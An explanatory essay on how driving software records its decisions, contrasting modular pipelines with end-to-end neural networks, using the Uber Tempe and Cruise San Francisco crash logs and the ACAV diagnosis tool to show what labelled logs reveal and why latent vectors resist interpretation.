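# Logging and traceability in end-to-end driving networks

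## How driving software is built, and what its records are for

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. The software receives readings from cameras and other sensors and sends commands for steering, acceleration and braking. It can also store what it received, calculated and commanded. Engineers, crash investigators, regulators and courts use these records to investigate why a car behaved as it did, and how much they can learn depends heavily on how the developers built the software.

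Suppose that two cars from different makers each fail to brake for the same person, who is carrying a large box across a dark road. The first car's log contains the entry "unknown object, 22 metres ahead". The second car's log contains the camera video and the software's planned path, which runs straight on. The video shows the person, but the log is equally consistent with the software missing them, classing them as something harmless like a drifting bag, or detecting them and predicting that they would stop. An engineer with the first log can at least start by examining the part that could not name the object and whatever rule let the car keep its speed towards an unnamed object.

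### The modular pipeline

Developers have traditionally split driving into separate jobs, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes in order. Perception finds and classifies objects, marks out the drivable surface, and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. Prediction forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a safe and comfortable path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

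In a modular pipeline, each job has its own software component. Components pass each other fixed sets of values, such as an object's type, position and speed, at handover points called interfaces. Some of these values are intermediate decisions, meaning settled, nameable results such as "pedestrian" or "yield" that later computation depends on. A pipeline can have many components. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, ran around thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

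Since the values at each interface already have names, a developer can produce a readable log just by writing them to disk. Tampuu and colleagues count this as a major advantage, because someone can trace a malfunction back to the first error, such as a missed detection. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that fixed interfaces also let engineers test one part against its specification and replace it without proving the whole system safe again. They add that in newer designs, where prediction and planning influence each other in a loop, the car may do something undesirable even when every value crossing every interface is permissible. Checking such a car's log line by line might therefore not reveal the problem.

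The larger drawback is that an interface discards whatever its designers left out. Perception modules commonly reduce each moving object to a three-dimensional box, so the planner gets no other information about it. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a car hidden in the dark whose headlights reflect off other objects, a clue that a list of object locations cannot include. They also describe a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street the car should slow down because a child may follow the ball, while on a motorway sharp braking may be worse than hitting it. To handle both, the perception engineers must first define "ball" as a category, and the control engineers must then give it a different cost in each setting.

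Developers have grown tired of handling the many rare cases like these one by one. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list all the variables needed for good driving. If he is right, the short fixed vocabulary that makes a modular log easy to read also limits how well the car can drive.

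### Neural networks and latent vectors

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. A camera image enters as a list of brightness values. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. A training program sets the weights, rather than engineers choosing them by hand, by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs come close to the ones the developers want.

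The trouble with logging begins with the lists of numbers in the middle of this calculation, called latent vectors. The network uses a latent vector to represent a scene internally, and no single number in it has a meaning assigned in advance. Understanding AI describes a 2024 Waymo research system that computes such a vector for each object. Some of the numbers probably indicate whether the object is a fire truck or a tree trunk, and others may reflect the position of a pedestrian's head and limbs. These interpretations are uncertain because the training process determined the format and no engineer wrote a key to it.

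A car can store a latent vector, which is a list of numbers, as easily as it stores its speed. The second car in the example above might have stored thousands of these numbers for every moment before the crash, but an investigator would find none labeled "pedestrian".

A fused network is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path without having to produce human-readable output in between. Some designs produce steering and acceleration directly instead of a path. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network called ALVINN that was already producing steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder in 1988.

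### End-to-end training is a way of training

When developers train the parts of a pipeline separately, each part has its own target. The perception network, for example, learns to match objects that people have labelled in images, and its score doesn't directly measure how well the car drives. End-to-end training uses one target for all the parts and trains them together by sending the error in the final driving output back through the whole network.

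A little notation shows how. Write *x* for the camera data, *z* for the latent vector and *y* for the planned path. The first stretch of the network computes *z* from *x* using weights *θ*, and the second stretch computes *y* from *z*. The training program compares *y* with the path that a competent human driver took and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out how a small change in *θ* would alter the loss, by multiplying rates of change:

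∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

These rates of change are gradients, and the procedure for computing them backwards from the output is backpropagation. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers *L* and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Driving errors therefore determine the corrections to the weights used for perception. No term in the product depends on whether a person could read *z*. Developers often follow this imitation stage with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins and also doesn't depend on whether a person could read *z*.

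End-to-end training can produce a system of separate modules as well as one unreadable block. Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of AI foundations, argued in a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Waymo's Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Dragomir Anguelov* (2025), that the term "end-to-end" describes a training strategy and does not specify the architecture. Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Backpropagation allows this because it needs a rate of change at every step, which developers can provide with one large component or with several.

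Chen and colleagues agree that an end-to-end system need not be a single black box, and they point to leading designs that keep modules and optimise them jointly. But the field uses "end-to-end" loosely. Tampuu and colleagues apply it to any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, regardless of how many stages developers trained it in. So when a company calls its car "end-to-end", an investigator learns very little about what the log will contain.

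The training method has some influence on the interfaces between modules. A hard label that jumps from "cyclist" to "pedestrian" provides no useful gradient, which is one reason developers who train modules together tend to pass probabilities or latent vectors between them.

### From strictly modular to fully fused

In a strictly modular system, engineers define every interface by hand and build or train each part separately. In a less modular design, developers train the parts together but keep a bottleneck, a readable set of values through which all information must pass to reach the planner. In a still less modular design, the interface carries latent vectors, and the network also computes side outputs from them. These are readable predictions, such as a list of objects, that are not passed to the planner. The least modular design is a fused network that outputs only a path.

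Writers disagree about which design most of the industry now uses. Ullrich and colleagues describe the current state of the art as predominantly modular, with neural networks inside the modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez, writing within weeks of them, see a decisive shift to end-to-end systems by 2024–2025. They probably differ because the first paper surveys the research literature, while the second follows product launches, above all Tesla's.

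Waymo places itself between the poles. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that passes learned vectors between large components, also produces structured results such as objects, and is trained by backpropagation through the whole system. The company has since moved to fewer and larger models, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) denies that this means "a single, black box" and warns that decisions in pure end-to-end systems are hard to understand. Waymo has a commercial interest in that warning. Its vice president of onboard software made a similar case against competitors' single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

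In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), described a single network that takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action, without explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. He estimated that thirty seconds of input could come to about two billion units of data, which the network must reduce to two values, one for steering and one for acceleration. The system also produces outputs that people can read, but he called them auxiliary. He acknowledged that Tesla had once favoured explicit modules because they were much easier to debug.

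Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, takes a similar approach to Tesla's. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed that, at a very simple level, the system is a giant network that takes in sensor data and outputs motion. Kendall thinks it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable enough for someone to trace an outcome to a single line of code or a single cause. He may well be right, but most readers of a log would ask for less than that. The investigator in the opening example would be content to learn whether the software had registered a person.

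These self-descriptions deserve some suspicion. Understanding AI argues that the designs differ less than either side admits, because Waymo's would closely resemble Tesla's and Wayve's without the component that fuses its sensor data into individual objects. Wayve's own diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details about it.

### Log, traceability, auditability and explanation

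A log is a time-stamped record of values the system received, computed or sent. For example, an entry might show that at 21:14:07 the car was travelling at 38 km/h and the brake command was zero, but it need not include the reason the command was zero.

Traceability is the ability to follow an action back to the inputs, software version and internal results that produced it. For example, an engineer might trace a late brake command back to the planned path, the object list behind that path, the camera frames behind the list and the exact software release. If the log omits the release number, the engineer may be unable to trace the command even with every sensor reading, because an update may have changed the weights since. Chen and colleagues call engineering work such as version control crucial for deploying end-to-end systems, and note that public information about current practice is limited.

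Auditability is the ability of someone outside the development team to check claims about the system against its records. If a manufacturer states that its car began braking a second and a half before impact, an investigator can audit the claim only if she can obtain the record, decode it and check that nobody altered it. A car may be fully traceable for its maker, who has the decoding tools and the old software releases, but not auditable by anyone else.

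An explanation tells a person why the system acted as it did, such as "the car slowed because a cyclist was merging". It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the action. The sentence about the cyclist could be clear and plausible but wrong, if the car really slowed for a shadow. In *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze distinguish tests of faithfulness from user studies, which measure whether people find an explanation intelligible or trustworthy, and they report that research on driving has relied mostly on user studies. In one of their own studies, positive comments about trust increased only among participants who heard why the car had not done something else. That finding is about passengers' confidence, which an unfaithful explanation might have raised just as much.

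Official documents tend to combine these notions. Omeiza and Kunze cite a recommendation from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, repeated in an early Law Commission consultation, that people should be able to interrogate driving systems after an incident, that the systems' decisions must be explainable, and that key data from before, during and after an accident must be stored. A manufacturer could fully meet the storage requirement with video and speed data without making the system any easier to interrogate or its decisions any easier to explain.

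### Who reads the log

Omeiza and Kunze list the people who may need an account of what a vehicle did, including passengers, pedestrians, developers, technicians, auditors, regulators, accident investigators and insurers. They don't list courts, which may demand more of such an account than anyone else.

The engineer fixing a fault wants to know which part went wrong and what change would fix it. She works inside the company, can gather hundreds of similar events and can rerun the software on the stored inputs. The label "unknown object" helps her narrow the search. If she has only the video and the path, she can retrain the network on more scenes of people carrying boxes and check whether it now brakes. This may fix the fault without identifying it.

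Crash investigators have one event to study and usually can't experiment as freely as engineers can. They need to establish what happened, in what order, and what the system had registered at each point. Clocks must agree across sensors and software, because a half-second error can change the conclusion about whether the car detected a person too late or detected them in time and did not react. Investigators also depend on the manufacturer for data formats and decoding, so auditability matters more to them than to engineers.

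After a crash, a regulator asks whether the system meets the rules and whether the same failure is likely in other cars running the same software. If every car records the same named values, the regulator can count how often cars maintained their speed as they approached unidentified objects. Video can also support such a count, but someone has to review it, and it shows only what was in front of the cars.

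A court must decide who is responsible, and on what proof. Omeiza and Kunze describe accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision complied with the applicable standards and to hold someone responsible if it did not. A judge may first have to establish whether the person or the software was driving, and the opposing side will challenge any record that the manufacturer alone produced and interpreted. The recorders required by law store data such as speed, braking and whether the automated system was on. These data can help establish who or what was driving, but they would not show whether either car had recognised the person with the box.

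## Why a separate classifier leaves a usable record

A simplified car with two components shows when the word "pedestrian" in a log is worth having. A classifier, the part of perception that names objects, takes sensor data *x* and computes a label *y*. A planner takes the label and computes an action *a*, such as braking. (In the account of training above, *y* stood for the planned path; here it is the label.)

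y = f(x)

a = g(y)

The case for the record rests on three premises:

1. The software passes *y* across an interface, where it can also write *y* to the log.
2. People agreed beforehand what each value of *y* means, so anyone can check it against the video.
3. The planner receives nothing of *x* except *y*.

If all three hold, any two scenes with the same label lead to the same action, however else they differ. The camera may have captured a pedestrian's white shoes or the direction of her gaze, but these could have affected the brakes only by changing the label. So the label *y* accounts for everything that perception contributed to the action.

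The classifier's logged label lets an investigator locate a fault. Suppose the video shows a person and the car drove on. If the logged label is "drifting bag", perception failed, and if it is "pedestrian", planning failed. To check whether both failed, an engineer can feed the planner the correct label, *y\**, and compute g(*y\**). If the car still wouldn't have braked, the planner needs repair as well.

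According to *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues, 2020), the perception module in a fatal Tesla crash mistook a white trailer for sky, and the error passed down the pipeline. Nothing about a "sky" label would trigger the planner to brake. Without a record of that label, an investigator could easily blame the planner, because it produced the fatal path.

Real pipelines have more than one interface, and their components store earlier values, so the action depends on a series of labels, not just the latest one.

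### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to intervene in emergencies. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, includes a timeline of what the software recorded.

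Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and from the object's track, the series of places where the sensors had already found it. A vehicle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of continuing along the lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the old track and started a new one.

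Shortened to its changes of class and path, the NTSB's timeline runs as follows, with the inference that each entry supports.

| Seconds before impact | Recorded class | Predicted path | What an investigator can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | The sensors found her early enough for the car to stop |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | The laser sensor found something new, with no track and no speed |
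| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The change of class cost the software her track |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Prediction applied a car's usual behaviour to a person crossing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and left lane | Perception was unstable, and each change reset the prediction |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The label was closer to the truth, but the track was gone again |
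| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | Prediction assumed that a bicycle follows its lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The planner responded with a path around a still object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The software registered an emergency and withheld braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The planner chose an alert and a gradual slowdown |

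The software never classed the woman as a pedestrian, so perception failed by the simple test. But the log entries also point to a separate fault in prediction. She was walking steadily across the road, and a few seconds of positions would have shown her sideways movement, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label. A wrong but steady label might have been safer, because the software would have kept her track. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes.

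The log of the last 1.2 seconds suggests that the problem was in the planner. It showed a bicycle fully in the car's path, which was reason enough to brake whether or not anyone was riding it. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds just to reach 7 m/s², which was more time than the car had left before it hit her at 39 mph.

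The log lets an engineer distinguish three faults that need different repairs: an unstable classifier, a prediction rule that discarded evidence, and a planning rule that delayed braking. From video and speed data alone, an engineer might well have concluded that the sensors missed her.

The investigators needed more than the log. The entry "stationary" doesn't show that the software had just dropped her track, and Uber had to tell them the rule for dropping tracks. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also supplied the summary of the data and, when investigators asked, a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators could check the car's recorded speed and motion against data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two agreed, but the published findings describe no second source for the labels. Even with Uber's help, a slight communication delay made it impossible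 to tell whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

Uber later ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That fits the diagnosis, but it was Uber's own test, and the new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much any one repair mattered.

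The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone, rather than any of these software faults. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. Finding a fault in the software does not settle how much responsibility should be assigned to the software.

### San Francisco, October 2023

In a crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, the recorded mistake was about the collision itself. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

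Cruise (2024) filed a heavily redacted technical review by the engineering firm Exponent with California's utilities regulator. Exponent traced the second movement to one wrong value, the software's classification of the collision as a side impact. The software responded to a side impact by moving the car to the outermost lane and stopping there. The correct response was an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was. In the notation above, *y* was wrong, and *a* followed from *y* as the designers had intended.

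Exponent could trace the error back another step, to an inaccurate track of the pedestrian's position that the collision detector relied on. According to a passage of the review quoted in The Autopian, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg just before impact. Without consistent detections, the track placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

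The records also let Exponent rule out misclassification as a factor in what the car did after the impact. The software had recognised the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds, but after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian. g("pedestrian") and g("unidentified object") were therefore the same action, so the missing label can't explain the dragging.

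It also found that a map error contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position. A log of object labels alone would not have shown this error, because the map was a separate input to the decision.

Cruise could then publicly name the faulty part. According to the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, the safety recall Cruise filed in November 2023 concerned the "Collision Detection Subsystem" and affected 950 vehicles.

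According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used the published documents to put together a more detailed timeline, which shows that the car performed less well in the seconds before the impact. It stopped tracking the pedestrian steadily two seconds before it hit her. Braking any time up to 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, but the car sent its brake command only 0.25 seconds before.

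Koopman's timeline also contains a failure that the simple test handles badly. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with the two colliding. Neither prediction was obviously wrong, but the software didn't check for collisions between other road users, so it never produced a value for this danger that it could pass on or record. An investigator can still find the failure if she thinks to compare the two correct entries.

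### Automating the diagnosis

Diagnosing one crash by hand takes a long time, and simulation testing can produce hundreds. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, built a program that diagnoses recorded crashes from the messages modules exchange. Because the program doesn't need access to the modules' internals, it is a fairly direct test of the interface argument.

ACAV first cuts the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and lines up the messages from the map, localisation, perception, prediction and planning modules. It then groups similar frames and discards stretches where nothing relevant happened, such as driving with no junction and no other traffic nearby. In the tests, this removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the safety-critical ones.

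The program then checks the remaining frames against rules drawn from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook. One rule flags any decision to overtake at a junction or crosswalk. For suspicious frames, the program plots distance along the car's route against time. Every other road user is a block covering the stretch of road it will occupy at a given time, and the car's speed plan is a curve that must miss every block to be safe.

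ACAV draws the blocks twice, once where the software predicted that the others would be and once where the rest of the recording shows that they went. It then asks a series of questions:

- Did the software mark the other vehicle as one to ignore? If so, the cause is a wrong priority.
- Did the planned curve miss the predicted block but hit the actual one? Then the software mispredicted the other vehicle's path.
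- Was the prediction sound, but the curve hit a block anyway? Then planning was at fault, either in the decision (to overtake, for example) or in the speed.
- Was the plan safe, but the car failed to follow it? Then the car was out of control, for instance because it skidded.

In one example, the car chose to overtake a vehicle near a junction because it had failed to predict where a second vehicle would go. By the time it predicted correctly and decided to yield, the car was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. Someone who read only the final entry before the crash would have seen a correct decision to yield and missed the earlier prediction error.

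Sun and colleagues tested ACAV in a simulator on Apollo, a modular driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. ACAV found at least one cause in 103 of 110 crash recordings, and the researchers checked these results by replaying the recordings. The success rate is less impressive because all the crashes took place in simulated rain or snow and ACAV found "out of control" in all 103, which does little to distinguish one crash from another. It also found 51 wrong path predictions and 67 cases of unsafe speed planning, and it often found several causes in one crash.

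In a harder test with known causes, the researchers planted eight kinds of fault in Apollo's prediction and planning code, one at a time, and collected 1,206 crashes. ACAV identified the planted fault in 96% of the crashes from prediction faults and 86% of those from planning faults. Most of its misses came when related causes occurred together, such as a reckless overtaking decision that also led to a skid. The researchers accept that planted faults don't reflect the ones found in real systems.

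None of the eight faults was in perception, and none of ACAV's five categories of cause covers it. ACAV uses later messages in the same recording to work out where other road users actually went. If perception never reported a cyclist, the cyclist would presumably be missing from both the predicted and the actual blocks. Investigators in Tempe and San Francisco could compare the labels with video, which ACAV doesn't use.

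ACAV detected fewer kinds of error on Autoware, another driving system, because Autoware's messages had no field for an obstacle's priority or for the driving decision. It could still detect wrong path predictions, bad speed plans and loss of control, but not wrong priorities or bad decisions. Autoware is modular too, so separate modules alone don't guarantee a diagnosis. Someone also has to define a field for each value that an investigator will later want.

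### Where the premises give way

Even a perfect log of labels records only what the classifier decided, not why, because a neural network reaches a label such as "bicycle" through latent vectors. The published entries from Tempe don't show why the label kept changing. The NTSB wrote that the software never classed the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. That is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own description of the software, which could predict a path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as long as it kept classing her as one. The missing allowance explains the bad predictions better than the bad labels.

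An investigator may need to know only that perception failed and when, but the engineer has to retrain the classifier without knowing which feature of the scene caused the error.

Even when labels have agreed meanings, it can be unclear whether one is wrong. Uber's classes included "pedestrian" and "bicyclist", and the woman was on foot with a bicycle. The NTSB reasonably treated "pedestrian" as the right answer, but the classifier's designers could have drawn the line elsewhere, and whether *y* was wrong depends partly on that choice. The label "other" is even harder to mark right or wrong, because it means only that the classifier could not identify the object. The prediction module then treated the object as stationary.

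A classifier typically computes a score for each possible class and reports the class with the highest. Suppose it gives "bicycle" 0.41, "pedestrian" 0.39 and "other" 0.20. The log will show "bicycle", just as it would if the score had been 0.99, though a tiny change in the next frame could flip the label. The label changes in Tempe could have come from near-ties like this or from a classifier that was confidently wrong in different ways from moment to moment, and the two problems need different repairs. Designers also set a minimum score below which the software reports no object, so a blank entry may mean an empty road or a person whose score was just under the minimum.

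If the planner receives only the label, a record of the label is usable without the classifier's scores, because the scores can affect the action only through the label. The scores are still worth storing for diagnosis, and a few numbers per object take up little space.

The premise that the planner receives only *y* is the one that fails most often in real cars, and a log of labels can then be misleading, as the Cruise car shows. Its last correct "pedestrian" label came 0.3 seconds before impact, and its brake command followed 0.05 seconds later. According to Koopman, the car braked because a different output indicated "occupied space" ahead, and the software treated whatever filled the space as a possible vulnerable road user. Anyone reading only the label and the brake command would instead conclude that the car braked because it recognised a person.

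The planner's output is a = g(y, u), where *y* is the label and *u* is everything else that reaches the planner. An investigator who has only *y* can no longer be sure what perception contributed. Logging *u* as well, including positions, speeds, tracks, map data and occupied space, solves this, and the argument then holds for *y* and *u* together. In the Cruise car these extra values had names and units, so Exponent could compare them with the video. If *u* includes a latent vector, no one can check that part in the same way.

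## What is missing when perception and planning are one network

In a fused network, the planning stage receives the camera's information only as latent vectors, which carry no labels. Depending on what counts as a decision, the network may have decided whether a person was there without recording it.

### What counts as an intermediate decision

A value inside a driving system is an intermediate decision if it passes three tests:

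- **Settled:** the software has fixed on one of several alternatives, and later steps work only from that one.
- **Nameable:** people can say what the value means in terms of the road, so they can check it against video.
- **Relied on:** if an engineer changed the value and nothing else, the planned path could change.

The label "bicycle" in the Tempe log is nameable and settled, and the car relies on it. A classifier's score of 0.41 for "bicycle" is nameable but not settled, because other classes are still possible. A "bicycle" icon on the passenger's screen is nameable and settled, but the car doesn't rely on it if the planner never receives it.

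The later layers of a fused network rely on its latent vector, but the vector's numbers vary continuously and no one has named them. The design doesn't require any of them to behave like a decision, for example by staying near zero on empty roads and jumping to one when a person appears. A trained network could still happen to contain such a number, but an engineer would have to find it by experiment.

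### PilotNet

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early fused network, built at the chipmaker NVIDIA and later named PilotNet, that turned single camera images into steering commands. It had about 250,000 weights, and the team collected about 72 hours of human driving to train it. They deliberately left out intermediate decisions to avoid having to recognise human-chosen features, such as lane markings and guard rails, and write rules about them.

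PilotNet's designers intended its first layers to extract features from the image and its last three to act as a controller, but they noted that end-to-end training makes it impossible to separate the two functions cleanly. A layer meant for perception may also do some of the steering.

Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, defended this choice. In their experience, hand-built interfaces lost crucial information, and they accepted the loss of "fine-grained explainability" to get high performance. Their best version drove about 500 km on highways between human takeovers, using one camera. That is a good result for lane keeping, but it doesn't show that a readable interface would have made PilotNet worse. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, also warn that poorly designed interfaces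 lose information, but their remedy is better interfaces between modules.

### Which premise fails

The argument for a usable record fails for a more recent network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) builds a small research planner that uses one front camera. Its image network produces a grid of 32 by 32 patches, each described by 384 numbers. A separate vector of 384 numbers starts with the car's recent motion and its route instruction (straight, left or right), then gathers information from the grid in four rounds. The network computes its candidate paths and their scores from this vector.

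Everything in the image that affects the plan must therefore pass through those 384 numbers, and the car can log them there. Two premises of the interface argument hold, perhaps better than in the Cruise car, where several kinds of output reached the planner. But the premise that people agreed beforehand what each value means does not hold.

Without agreed meanings for the logged numbers, an engineer can't use the log to locate a fault. In the modular car, she could compare the label with the video, then feed the planner the correct label and see whether it braked. In the end-to-end network, she can't know which 384 numbers would represent "pedestrian" correctly. She could borrow the vector from another scene with a pedestrian, but that scene would also differ in speed, lighting and road layout.

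*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) says that developers of end-to-end models repeatedly change the training data and retrain, guided mainly by best guesses.

### Why training does not label the numbers

One might hope that a network trained to brake for people would end up with a number that means "person". A small example shows why it needn't. Let the latent vector *h* have two numbers, the first tracking "person ahead" and the second tracking "wet road". The network computes braking by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. With *h* = (0.8, 0.2) and weights *w* = (1, 0), braking is

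1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8

Now rotate both *h* and *w* by 45 degrees, as if turning two arrows on a page together. The vector becomes about (0.42, 0.71) and the weights about (0.71, 0.71). Braking is

0.71 × 0.42 + 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.8

The result is the same because it depends only on the arrows' lengths and the angle between them, which the rotation does not change. Applying the same rotation to four scenes shows what happens to the meaning of each number.

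| Scene | Original *h* | Rotated *h* | Braking in both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, dry road | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.42, 0.71) | 0.8 |
| No person, wet road | (0.2, 0.8) | (−0.42, 0.71) | 0.2 |
| Person, wet road | (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 1.13) | 0.8 |
| No person, dry road | (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0.28) | 0.2 |

In the rotated form, the second number is 0.71 both for a person on a dry road and for a wet road with nobody on it. The first number is zero in the last two scenes, though only one includes a person. Neither number corresponds to "person" any more, but the car brakes exactly as before.

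Training on the driving output alone doesn't favour the readable form over the rotated one, because both give the same output in every scene and so have the same loss. Developers could add a penalty that is lower for the readable form, such as one on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 before rotation and about 1.41 after. But that penalty is an extra training target, and it favours having few large weights, whether or not people can name what those weights respond to.

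### Where real networks differ from the example

The example uses only multiplication and addition, but real networks also apply non-linear functions. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to the rotated vector for the wet, empty road, it would change (−0.42, 0.71) to (0, 0.71) and raise braking from 0.2 to 0.5. The original vector has no negative numbers, so it would pass through unchanged. Where a network applies such a function, rotation does change the driving, so training can make one form more likely than another. Reordering the numbers still doesn't change the driving, a property that *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses in a proof about language models.

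Even at these points, training favours whatever representation leads to the best driving. Gagvani and colleagues note that a single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things.

Transformers, the type of network in their planner, leave more room for rotation than the ReLU example suggests. A transformer carries a running vector *x* from one block of layers to the next. In simplified form, a block multiplies *x* by weights *W*ᵢₙ, applies a non-linear function σ, multiplies by weights *W*ₒᵤₜ, and adds the result back to *x*. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out how the weights can absorb a rotation *Q*. Replace *x* with *Qx*, *W*ᵢₙ with *W*ᵢₙ*Q*ᵀ and *W*ₒᵤₜ with *QW*ₒᵤₜ, where *Q*ᵀ is the reverse rotation. The block then computes

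*QW*ₒᵤₜ σ(*W*ᵢₙ*Q*ᵀ*Qx*) = *Q* · *W*ₒᵤₜ σ(*W*ᵢₙ*x*)

The weights undo the rotation before the non-linear function σ and restore it afterwards, so σ receives the same numbers as before. According to *ARO* (2026), the output of the whole transformer stays exactly the same as long as every layer shares the rotation. LayerNorm, a common rescaling step, breaks the symmetry because it subtracts the average of the numbers. *GLF-Q* (2026) adjusts vision transformers, which process images, to deal with this step and then applies a shared rotation to them.

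Engineers already use such rotations. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models so that they can run on four-bit numbers. If a carmaker rotated its driving network the same way, the car would drive the same, apart from rounding, but log different numbers for the running vector.

The training procedure can still favour some directions over others. Adam, which Gagvani and colleagues used, scales its correction to each weight separately, so it doesn't treat all rotations alike. The example therefore shows only that a low driving loss is no evidence of a readable number, though one could still appear.

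### Recording every internal value

If labels are missing, a manufacturer might offer to record all the numbers instead. For the planner's vector, this costs almost nothing. At two bytes per number and ten times a second, the rate is

384 × 2 × 10 = 7,680 bytes a second

An hour of driving takes up about 28 megabytes. Cost is therefore no excuse for leaving this vector out of the log.

Storing every value the network computes takes much more space. The grid of image patches alone has 32 × 32 × 384 = 393,216 numbers. Storing it at the same rate takes about 7.9 megabytes a second, or 28 gigabytes an hour, which is 1,024 times as much as the vector. If an image network had a dozen layers of that size, storing their outputs would take about 340 gigabytes an hour for a single camera, not counting the values computed inside each layer. An engineer could in principle recompute these values with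 the original software and sensor data.

The larger recording contains more numbers, but nobody has named those either.

The small recording is still worth keeping because engineers may later learn to read it. If they work out which combination of numbers tracks people, they can apply it to vectors stored before the crash, provided they know which software version produced those vectors. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained copies of a transformer, and successive versions within one training run, compute the same function but differ by a rotation. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from small language models. If it also holds for driving networks, a method for reading one release could give wrong results on the next, even if the two cars drove alike.

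### Information without a label

A fused network still represents some information about the scene between image and path. Tesla's Elluswamy described a system without explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries, but its latent vectors can still contain information about them. In the rotated example, the "person" value of 0.8 can't be read from either number alone, but anyone who knows the right weights can recover it.

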